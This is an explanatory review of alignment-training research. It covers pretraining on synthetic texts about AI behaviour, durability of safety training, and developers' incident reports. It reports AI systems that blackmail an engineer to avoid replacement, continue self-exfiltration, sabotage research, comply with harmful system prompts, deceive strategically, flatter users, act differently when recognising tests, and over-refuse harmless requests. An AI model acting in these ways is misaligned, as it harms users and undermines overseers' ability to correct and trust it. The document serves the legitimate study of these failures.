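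The team then gave all four models the same post-training, using 2.15 million conversations for SFT and 270,000 pairs of answers for DPO. They also tested the models with a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request) asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. With this prompt, the model pretrained on unfiltered text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the good examples.

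Standard post-training therefore did not remove the difference. However, its safety examples were mostly about requests for dangerous or toxic material, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at the tested behaviour might have reduced the difference further.

After post-training, the model with added documents about misbehaving AIs surprisingly chose misaligned actions less often than the model pretrained on unfiltered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that many examples of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

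Good behaviour came with a modest decline in other abilities. The average score on seven tests of knowledge and skill fell from 49% to 45%, with the largest drops, of 11 points each, on easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning. The team had the budget for only one pretraining run per mixture, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Training the assistant's voice from the first token

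Tice and colleagues' documents mostly describe good conduct from the outside. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (SPP), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) train the model to speak as the assistant itself from the beginning of pretraining. They first wrote a constitution, a document that sets out in numbered articles the values the assistant should have, and then had a language model use it to write short reflections on ordinary web documents.

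Each reflection appears at a random point in a document and responds only to the text before it. It is written in the first person and cites any articles of the constitution that seem relevant. A special marker just before the reflection shows that the assistant is speaking, and the same marker introduces the assistant's replies in post-training. The model is trained to predict both the document and the reflection.

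The team added reflections to about 51 million documents, or 10% of the total. These included every document that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal quantity of harmless text, so that the persona would not appear only beside harmful material. The reflections average 53 tokens each and added only about 0.55% to the training text.

For the main experiment, the team trained five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens:

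- The plain version had no reflections.
- The filtered version had no reflections and did not learn from the harmful documents.
- The early version had reflections throughout pretraining.
- The late version had the same reflections, but only in midtraining.
- The early-and-late version had them at both stages, so it trained on each reflection twice.

The early and late versions learned to predict exactly the same tokens in a different order, which makes this a good test of timing.

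All five versions then went through the same SFT on 300,000 single-turn exchanges, 90% of them general requests and 10% about safety. The language model that had written the reflections also wrote the replies, using the same voice and constitution. This step, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding, is supposed to connect the assistant role to the persona a model learned in pretraining.

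The early and early-and-late versions followed the constitution best, especially on a harder subset of the questions. They also made better choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so patients can keep taking it. Across the dilemmas, these two versions gave the highest priority to truthfulness and justice, while the other three favoured learning and creativity.

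The advantage of starting early was larger than when the team ran the same experiment on a smaller scale. The table shows the approximate lead from starting early, in percentage points.

| Comparison | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas, against the late version | 4 | 19 |
| Moral dilemmas, against the plain version | 2 | 18 |
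| Hard constitution questions, against the late version | 7 | 14 |

On the dilemmas, the early version led the late one by slightly more than it led the plain one, so adding reflections only in midtraining did not improve these choices at either scale. The growth in the lead is encouraging for SPP, but it was measured at only two sizes, with one training run each. The larger experiment also used both a larger model and more text, so it is unclear which of the two mattered.

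When SFT used the datasets' original replies instead of the rewritten ones, the early version lost most of its advantage on the dilemmas. The values it had learned in pretraining affected the assistant's choices mainly when post-training used a similar voice.

Another experiment shows that something did carry over from pretraining. The team removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions to which that article was relevant. Averaged over five articles, the early version cited the missing article at 21% of its rate after full SFT, while the plain version never cited it. Citing a principle is easier than acting on it, so this is better evidence that knowledge of the constitution survived than that the values did.

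### Whether the intervention has to come early

Tice and colleagues came to a different conclusion about timing. They compared adding documents about well-behaved AIs throughout base training, only during midtraining (the last 9% of base training), and only in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the end. Before post-training, the later the documents came, the more they reduced misaligned choices, even though the late versions used only about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, the model with documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, just two points less than the 15.2% for the model with documents only at the end.

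The disagreement affects how quickly a developer can try again after a poor result. If late training is enough, each attempt can reuse an existing base model and take a day or two. If the model has to learn values early, each attempt requires a new pretraining run, which can take weeks.

The two teams agree about resistance to hostile prompts. Minder and colleagues measured how often such prompts got a model to comply with a harmful request, and the late version matched or slightly beat the early one at both sizes. They suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals a model learns in post-training. The teams therefore disagree about values in unfamiliar dilemmas, where Minder and colleagues found that late training had no effect.

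Model size probably doesn't explain the difference. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the early version's lead was much greater in the larger model, but Tice and colleagues' models were more than twice the size of that model and had trained on slightly more text.

The difference more likely comes from how closely the training text resembled the test. Tice and colleagues' documents described thousands of situations much like those in their questions, and even their new questions came from the same subject. A model could do well by learning late in training that AIs in such situations choose the aligned action. Minder and colleagues' reflections were comments on ordinary web pages, and none dealt with the dilemmas in the test. To do well, a model had to apply general principles to situations it hadn't encountered, which may take longer to learn. Nobody has tried both kinds of text on both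 tests, so this remains a guess.

The form of the text may matter too. In Minder and colleagues' smaller experiments, a model trained on reflections in the third person scored about the same on the constitution questions as the plain version. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to follow several rules but showed it examples of following only some of them. The model learned a rule robustly only if midtraining or post-training included demonstrations of it. Baines and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough public evidence to be confident that midtraining can solve the central difficulties of aligning powerful systems.

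### Why behaviour added afterwards wears off

Developers and their customers often train an assistant further, for example to improve its mathematics or teach it about a company's products. This training can weaken the assistant's safe behaviour even when the examples are harmless.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviews two explanations. The first is shallow alignment. Qi and colleagues (2025) found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. A model may have learned to begin with a refusal, but if the reply begins differently, it may continue much as it would have before safety training. A small change to the opening tokens can then bring back much of the base model's behaviour.

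The second explanation is alignment elasticity, a model's tendency to revert to the behaviour of its pretraining text. Ji and colleagues (2025) derived it from a theory that treats a language model as a way of compressing data. According to the theory, further training disturbs what a model learned from a dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. SFT uses far less data than pretraining, so further training should disturb what the model learned in SFT far more.

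Both explanations give a reason to include examples of good behaviour in the pretraining text. If a model does drift back towards that text, the examples make the drift less harmful.

### How well early safety training lasts

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines "native safety" as safe behaviour that a model acquires in pretraining and keeps through later training. The study compared two models with 1.7 billion parameters: SmolLM2, which had ordinary pretraining, and SafeLM, whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages into safer versions, refusals and moral lessons before pretraining. Both models received the same safety post-training, and Shang's team then trained them on school mathematics problems.

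The table gives the average attack success rate, which is the share of requests the model complied with, on four sets of harmful requests. The last column gives the average score on four tests of general ability, taken before the mathematics training.

| Model | Attack success before mathematics training | Attack success after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
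| SmolLM2 | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 with SafeLM as its teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |

SafeLM kept nearly all of its safety, but its general ability was very poor. It scored 26.6% on a knowledge test with four options per question and 21.1% on a common-sense test with five, barely better than guessing. A model that weak may give fewer harmful answers partly because it gives fewer useful answers of any kind. In Minder and colleagues' tests, SafeLM also refused a third of harmless requests. When they replaced its post-training with their own, it refused only 17%, but attacks succeeded more often.

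The last row of the table is more informative because that model was as capable as the ordinary one. The student model, SmolLM2, wrote replies to prompts from SafeLM's pretraining data, and training moved its token probabilities towards SafeLM's. Its attack success rate rose by 5.0 points after the mathematics training, compared with 11.6 points for SmolLM2 with ordinary safety post-training and 0.6 for SafeLM. The student therefore gained about 60% of SafeLM's advantage in durability without safety pretraining.

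This suggests that some of the durability comes from the content and method of the training, and that a developer can add it later. The student fell short of the original, particularly in harder conditions. When at least a fifth of the further training data was harmful, the student was no safer than a model with ordinary post-training. SafeLM did better, but attacks still succeeded 23% of the time when a fifth of the data was harmful and 41% when two-fifths was. Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained model to study, so they can't show whether the safety of others would last as well.

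Li and colleagues argue that cleaning up the pretraining text isn't enough, because a model can infer harmful answers from harmless facts. They trained small models on facts about imaginary drugs, removing every statement that named a drug as a way to cause a given harm but keeping statements about side effects. The models could still work backwards from a side effect to the drug that causes it, and attacks succeeded 31% of the time before further training and 43% after it. Removing the side-effect statements as well brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

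Their alternative is to train the model to check its own output. They inserted a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining text, and trained the model to stop after an "unsafe". Post-training used the same format. For comparison, they trained another model with the verdicts only in post-training.

The model that had practised giving verdicts since pretraining identified 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for the model that learned to give them only in post-training, though it also raised slightly more false alarms. Both models withstood further training on harmless data. Under harmful training, the model that learned in post-training soon stopped giving verdicts, while the other retained the habit better.

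Even so, the protection depended heavily on the developer's help. In the main tests, the developer mixed a few of the model's original SFT examples into the new training data and prompted the model to begin each reply with a verdict. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time after harmless training and 7% after harmful training. Without those two measures, the rates were about 21% and 80%. A company that trains models for its customers can take both measures, but it can't force people who download a model and train it themselves to do so. Li and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem.

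### The last text before post-training

Two models can behave alike after SFT but differ in how well that behaviour lasts. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an early version of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They trained each copy on a different kind of text for 500 million tokens, about 1% of the model's training up to that point, and then gave all six the same SFT. The kinds of text included ordinary web text and text that described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft replies and then criticised those replies.

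After SFT, these two copies were within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction-following and general ability. DPO for helpfulness then reduced the web copy's refusals of harmful requests by 32 points and the safety copy's by 24. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task also reduced refusals more in the web copy (17 points) than in the safety copy (6 points). Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, so the safety copy's smaller drop was not due to learning less.

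The order of the training text mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two further copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the copy trained on the safety text last lost about 21 points under DPO, compared with about 36 for the copy trained on it first. This fits Minder and colleagues' finding that midtraining is enough for resistance to hostile prompts, and counts against the view that earlier is always better.

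The effect also depended on the amount of final text relative to earlier pretraining. The same 500 million tokens gave about 9 points of protection after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, but only 0.5 points after 4 trillion. Clear effects came from final text amounting to between 0.1% and 1% of the earlier training, which would be roughly 5 to 55 billion tokens for a model with as much pretraining as Olmo 3.

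The lasting effect was also a general tendency to refuse. The safety copy refused more harmless requests than the web copy did, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful their outputs were.

Minder and colleagues offer the best evidence that an early start helps values last. They trained all five of their versions on 60,000 examples from chemistry education. Every version became worse at following the constitution and at choosing well in the dilemmas, but the two that had reflections from the beginning remained ahead. Refusals did not last in any version. On one set of harmful requests, attack success rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, with no clear protection from the early start. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2% for all five, so for this kind of training it was more effective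 than anything the team had done in pretraining.

### Small models and forced choices

All of these pretraining experiments used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and the evidence on larger models is mixed. Minder and colleagues found that the advantage of early training grew with scale. Li and colleagues found that early training helped at every size they tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but that models that learned the safety verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size. A larger model may be able to learn from a few examples what a small model can learn only from a whole corpus.

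Relying on multiple-choice tests is another weakness. Tice and colleagues' models were not capable enough to use tools or carry out long tasks, so the team could measure only which action a model preferred. Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities their models gave to each option, because the models often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. A user who asked one of these models for advice on the same dilemma might therefore not have received the choice the test recorded.

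Even if taken at face value, the best scores fall far short of reliable behaviour. An agent with a 9% chance of choosing the misaligned action in each of ten independent decisions has a 61% chance of choosing it at least once. Tice and colleagues varied the wording and the order of the options, but they report averages, which do not show how consistently a model answers the same question.

### Stories about AI and what training rewards

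*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on an assistant's values. It was written before both main experiments. Claude behaves much more like the assistant it was trained to be than like the robots of science fiction. When it does misbehave, for example by flattering users, the cause is more often what post-training rewarded than its pretraining text. The group also expects reinforcement learning to make up more of training over time. Rewards for finishing difficult tasks could then teach a model to treat rules as obstacles, whatever stories it was pretrained on.

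The post cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about Claude cheating on its tasks. The model cheated more, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

Tice and colleagues' results support part of this argument. Spreading documents about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining did not leave the finished model worse than one trained on unfiltered text. But misalignment persisted after post-training in some of their other tests, which put such documents near the end of pretraining. The group's more practical point, that one more story about a dangerous AI makes very little difference, also looks sound, since Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of synthetic text to get their effects.

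Good examples are harder to reconcile with the argument, because they made a large difference that lasted through post-training. A reader of the post suggested that pretraining might still matter because a model may fall back on the characters it learned from text when a situation is very different from anything in post-training. Another reader suggested that a capable model could pretend to accept new values during post-training to keep those it had learned earlier. The AI Futures Project replied that a model would need to be able to pursue goals by the end of pretraining to do this, an ability the project expects to come mostly from later reinforcement learning.

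The experiments so far don't show how much early training would still matter after extensive reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues stopped at DPO, and Minder and colleagues used only SFT. Lu and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, but only on simple arithmetic tasks that didn't reward bad behaviour. The AI Futures Project is worried about long tasks, in which breaking a rule can be the quickest way to succeed.

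## What developers found when training had gaps

Commercial assistants are much larger than the models in those pretraining experiments and go through every stage of training. Their developers sometimes publish accounts of what went wrong. When a dataset was missing or a reward was badly chosen, the account can serve as a natural experiment, showing how the model behaved after an accident changed part of its training. But accidents rarely change only one thing, so they seldom show exactly what caused a fault in the model's behaviour.

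### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested snapshots of it from various points in its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes obedience to harmful system prompts as the most concerning problem. In one simulation, the system prompt cast the model as a shopping assistant for the dark web and told it not to moralise. When a user asked for weapons-grade nuclear material, an early snapshot searched for sellers and recommended one. In simulations with other prompts, snapshots ordered fentanyl and stolen identities or gave advice on attacking major infrastructure.

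Early snapshots of the model were normally strongly averse to harmful requests, but a system prompt could override this aversion. Anthropic investigated and found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. The final model behaved much better. For example, when a system prompt instructed the model to sell sham medical products through an advice app, early snapshots almost always complied, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

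Anthropic does not think that omitting the dataset was the only cause of the problem. Fixing it took several kinds of change to the fine-tuning, and the system card gives no result for restoring the dataset alone. The case is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests from users without learning to refuse the same requests in a system prompt, but it is much weaker evidence of how much data is needed to close such a gap.

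Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found that an early snapshot engaged in more strategic deception than any other leading model it had studied, and advised against using it even inside Anthropic. Anthropic attributes this largely to the same problem, the snapshot's obedience, since most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". That is plausible, but Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model to confirm it.

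Another fault survived into the final version of Claude Opus 4. In scenarios where the model had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued the escape. Ordinary training had hardly penalised this behaviour, and Anthropic added training against it only very late.

An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote as if Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company, had helped to train it. The habit came from its pretraining text, which included about 150,000 transcripts from an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers had told a model that Jones Foods was involved in its training. The transcripts had gone online without the instructions that explained the fiction. The behaviour appeared mostly when a prompt used the transcripts' distinctive format or raised animal welfare. Anthropic removed most of it, though not all, by training the model to answer the experiment's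 prompts as an older Claude model would. This is an unusually clear link between particular documents and a model's later behaviour, but after some small follow-up experiments, Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model more broadly.

The snapshots also give some idea of how much consistency the later stages add. The earliest ones behaved very differently from one run to the next and often played characters with undesirable goals. When testers asked about their aims, the answers ranged from spreading internet memes to ending human civilisation. The final model was much more consistent and usually described only harmless aims.

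### Why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail

In one test, the final Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails implied that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The system prompt told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as having the same values, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. The scenario left it no other way to avoid replacement. When it had ethical options, such as pleading with decision-makers, it strongly preferred them.

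Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the blackmail:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged it.
- Training for other purposes, such as improving the model's capabilities, had taught it habits that carried over badly.
- Safety training had a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

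The developers now think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools such as email. That had been enough when people mostly used Claude for conversation. In the blackmail test, they suggest, the model acted on its alignment prior, treating the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continuing it as an AI in such a story would.

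In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. Safety training seems to have been tied partly to the character of Claude, though not very firmly, since the model still sabotaged the research quite often under its own name.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried changing the alignment prior directly. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, then gave it SFT on general conversations. This model misbehaved significantly less than one that had the same SFT but no stories, although the stories were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios. The comparison model had no other training in place of the stories, so the experiment can't show which features of the stories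 mattered, and the researchers say they are unsure.

Their remaining evidence comes from reinforcement learning. If Anthropic's rewards had been causing the misbehaviour, more training on those rewards should have made it more frequent. Instead it became less frequent, even in a model without any special preparation. This counts against the first explanation, but less against the second, because the experiment used only training environments aimed at harmlessness and didn't test the effect of rewards for coding or mathematics.

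The success of new training data also doesn't show which explanation is right, since more training can correct bad habits as well as fill gaps. A gap in safety training is the best supported of the three explanations, but the experiments don't rule out a contribution from the others.

In *Training for Alignment* (2026), the economists Gao and Wolitzky model a similar idea mathematically. Their agent behaves as trained in the situations its training covered. In all other situations it follows its own bias, which training has only partly changed. The trainer usually does best to over-correct in the covered situations, because this shifts the bias further in the others. Under some pessimistic assumptions about which biases the agent could adopt, it may be better not to train the agent at all.

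### Examples of refusing and examples of reasoning

Filling the gap with examples of the right decision helped only a little. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the tests, in which an assistant with a strong goal could achieve it unethically. They kept transcripts in which the assistant declined to do so and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of them. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to 15%.

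They then generated new replies with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, and deleted these instructions before training. The assistant made the same decisions as before but devoted more of its reply to ethical reasoning. In one transcript generated without the instructions, an assistant that assesses damage to fishing boats analyses its situation at length, then rules out sabotaging a rival system in a sentence or two. In another, generated with the instructions, an assistant considers falsifying performance data, works through its duty to be honest and follow the rules, and decides to object openly to the unfair measure instead. Training on the replies generated with the instructions reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

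| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | none | 22% |
| Assistant declines to act unethically | about 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant declines and reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Assistant advises users on ethical problems | 3 million | about 1% |

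In the last dataset, the user rather than the AI faces the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences shut down more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a new limit, asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval instead. The conversations involve no tools and no threat to the AI, but training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data modelled on the tests.

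The quality of the answers mattered more than the subject. In the final step of producing the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to better fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no additional training. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, made little difference.

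### Which improvements carried over

A model that scored low on the blackmail test could still misbehave elsewhere, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in this assessment. The model trained on the advice dataset did best overall.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like the tests before releasing them. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues call training directly on a test risky because it can hide a general problem without solving it.

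Sonnet 4.5's good scores had another cause. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, pointed out in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Training on thousands of artificial dilemmas may have contributed to this, but that is a guess.

The researchers also tried to improve behaviour beyond the test scenarios by training base models on synthetic documents. These included blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, along with stories about well-behaved AIs. They then trained the models on general conversations. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and results were still improving with more text at 350 million tokens. About 12,000 of the stories portrayed characters who set healthy boundaries or stayed calm in difficult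 conversations. Adding these stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the other documents alone.

After this training, models gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, and the difference persisted in Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn a lot about Claude's character without fully treating that character as its own.

To see whether the gains would last through reinforcement learning, the team applied it to four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model. One had received only general SFT. The other three had started with the constitution documents, followed by either general SFT, examples of harmless behaviour, or conversations about the model's values. The advantage from the documents persisted in both the blackmail-style tests and a lighter version of the automated assessment. The smaller pretraining experiments had left open whether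 text from before post-training still matters after reinforcement learning, and this result partly answers that question.

But the rewards in this experiment favoured good behaviour, so it doesn't address the AI Futures Project's main worry, which was that a model would learn to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would prevent this.

The developers also tried to close the gap within reinforcement learning. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat-only environments, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, yet its scores on the blackmail-style tests improved faster. *Teaching Claude Why* calls the reduction in misbehaviour substantial in its introduction and small but significant in its detailed results. The second description seems safer.

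### A controlled test on open models

Outsiders cannot repeat experiments on Claude, but they can repeat those in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) because the team used open models and published its code. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave. The team added a stage between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

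A toy experiment shows the effect most cleanly. Researchers gave two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations expressing preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After SFT, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. Because both copies had the same SFT, only the earlier documents can explain why they generalized differently.

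The team then tested two larger models in scenarios where an email assistant learns that its company may replace it and has a chance to do harm, for example by leaking data. SFT consisted only of simple, single-exchange conversations. The table shows the average rate of harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
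| Spec documents, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

These are large effects, and the main results are averages over four training runs. However, the training documents covered the weakness that the scenarios tested, because the researchers had written the spec to address self-preservation, including passages on how fear of being shut down can distort judgment.

The benefit may also shrink with more post-training. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times less SFT data for similar results. But when the team increased the data to up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, and both versions came close to zero. For that model and test, the extra stage replaced a large amount of later training but did not produce behaviour that later training couldn't.

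Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared ways of writing a spec. They started with the same five rules and added either explanations of the values behind each rule or more detailed rules of about the same total length. Both versions worked better than the five rules alone. The explanations did more to prevent models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

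*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports mixed results from training gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to have a particular character. When harmful requests were presented as mathematics problems, the share of harmful answers fell from 8.1% to at most 1.4%. On a different test, however, subtly misaligned answers rose from 1.0% to between 15.0% and 40.5% after reinforcement learning based on a constitution, with the highest figure coming from the version whose rules were grounded in values. The increase is tentative because the researchers used a modified judge for this test and left the subtle cases out of their main results. Still, it suggests that training in good character may not improve every kind of behaviour at once.

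### An update that made GPT-4o worse

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

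OpenAI had made several changes to GPT-4o that looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The flattery did not come from too little training, because GPT-4o had already been through post-training and every update added more.

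A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary reward has 60% of the weight, the honest answer gets 0.72 in total and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours honesty. If its weight falls to 40%, the totals become 0.68 and 0.74, and training favours flattery. Neither reward has to change, and both may be useful on their own. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI's account gives no weights.)

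OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, as would be expected when a model flatters people. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because the user results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

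OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with a version that lacked only the new reward, so the exact cause remains uncertain. It is more certain that additional post-training made a widely used model less dependable, because OpenAI could compare the update with the previous version, and undoing that training restored the better behaviour.

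### The limits of developers' own accounts

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher was more cautious about such training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has applied the methods of Kutasov and colleagues to every production model since Opus 4.5, but Lindsey still lists cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, among recent misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems. He argues that developers increasingly need to examine models' internal activity to find the causes of such behaviour.

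The two accounts are compatible. The advice dataset and the documents improved behaviour outside the situations they described, but they may not improve it in every situation a model will encounter. The claim that these methods made Anthropic's released models safer is harder to check than the experiments. Anthropic made other changes to its training data, environments and rewards between Claude 4 and Opus 4.5, and it did not train a second Opus 4.5 without the new methods. Developers also decide which failures to write about, and outsiders usually can't inspect the data or repeat the training.

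Opus 4.5 had a 0% misbehaviour rate on the blackmail-style tests, but a perfect score only rules out high rates. For example, if a model behaves well in all 300 independent runs of a scenario, its true failure rate in that scenario could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The calculation also doesn't cover scenarios that nobody thought to test.

Models may also behave differently, and possibly worse, when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even where they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

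## How reliable extensively trained systems are

Outside testers do not depend on developers' accounts. They can give the same tasks to models from many companies, although they usually see each model only after its post-training is complete.

### Agents that repeat the same task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

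Each agent attempted every task five times. To score robustness, the team reworded each task in five ways and injected faults, such as failed logins, at a rate of 20%. After each task the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the record for broken rules.

Over those two years, accuracy rose much more than reliability. The overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated and broke fewer rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, even though the team had turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. Agents also tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order.

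Better calibration did not always help users identify failures. On GAIA, the newest models were no better than older ones at assigning higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some were worse.

Larger models were generally safer, more robust and better calibrated than smaller ones, but they were often less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem, so its runs vary more. The scoring may also contribute, since consistent failure scores as high as consistent success. A small model that always solves the same 20% of tasks and never solves the rest has an outcome consistency of 1. A large model that always solves half of the tasks, and solves the other half in 80% of runs, scores only 0.68, although it is right 90% of the time and most people would prefer it.

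The study covers only two sets of tasks and uses one set-up for connecting the models to tools in each. Faulty tasks can also make agents look less reliable than they are. When the team removed the 24 flawed airline tasks, almost every agent's predictability score rose, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

### Easy questions

A failure on a long task can have many causes, so it helps to look at single questions that people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

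The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The table gives the results for the five best models.

| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in four attempts within a family | 100% |
| Right every time, across repeats and variants | 80.5% to 92.4% (average 85.8%) |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score for being right every time, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Some weaker models did far worse. Of the 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that the paper compares most closely, the lowest scorer was right every time in only 18.6% of families, even though all 12 were right at least once in 98.5% or more.

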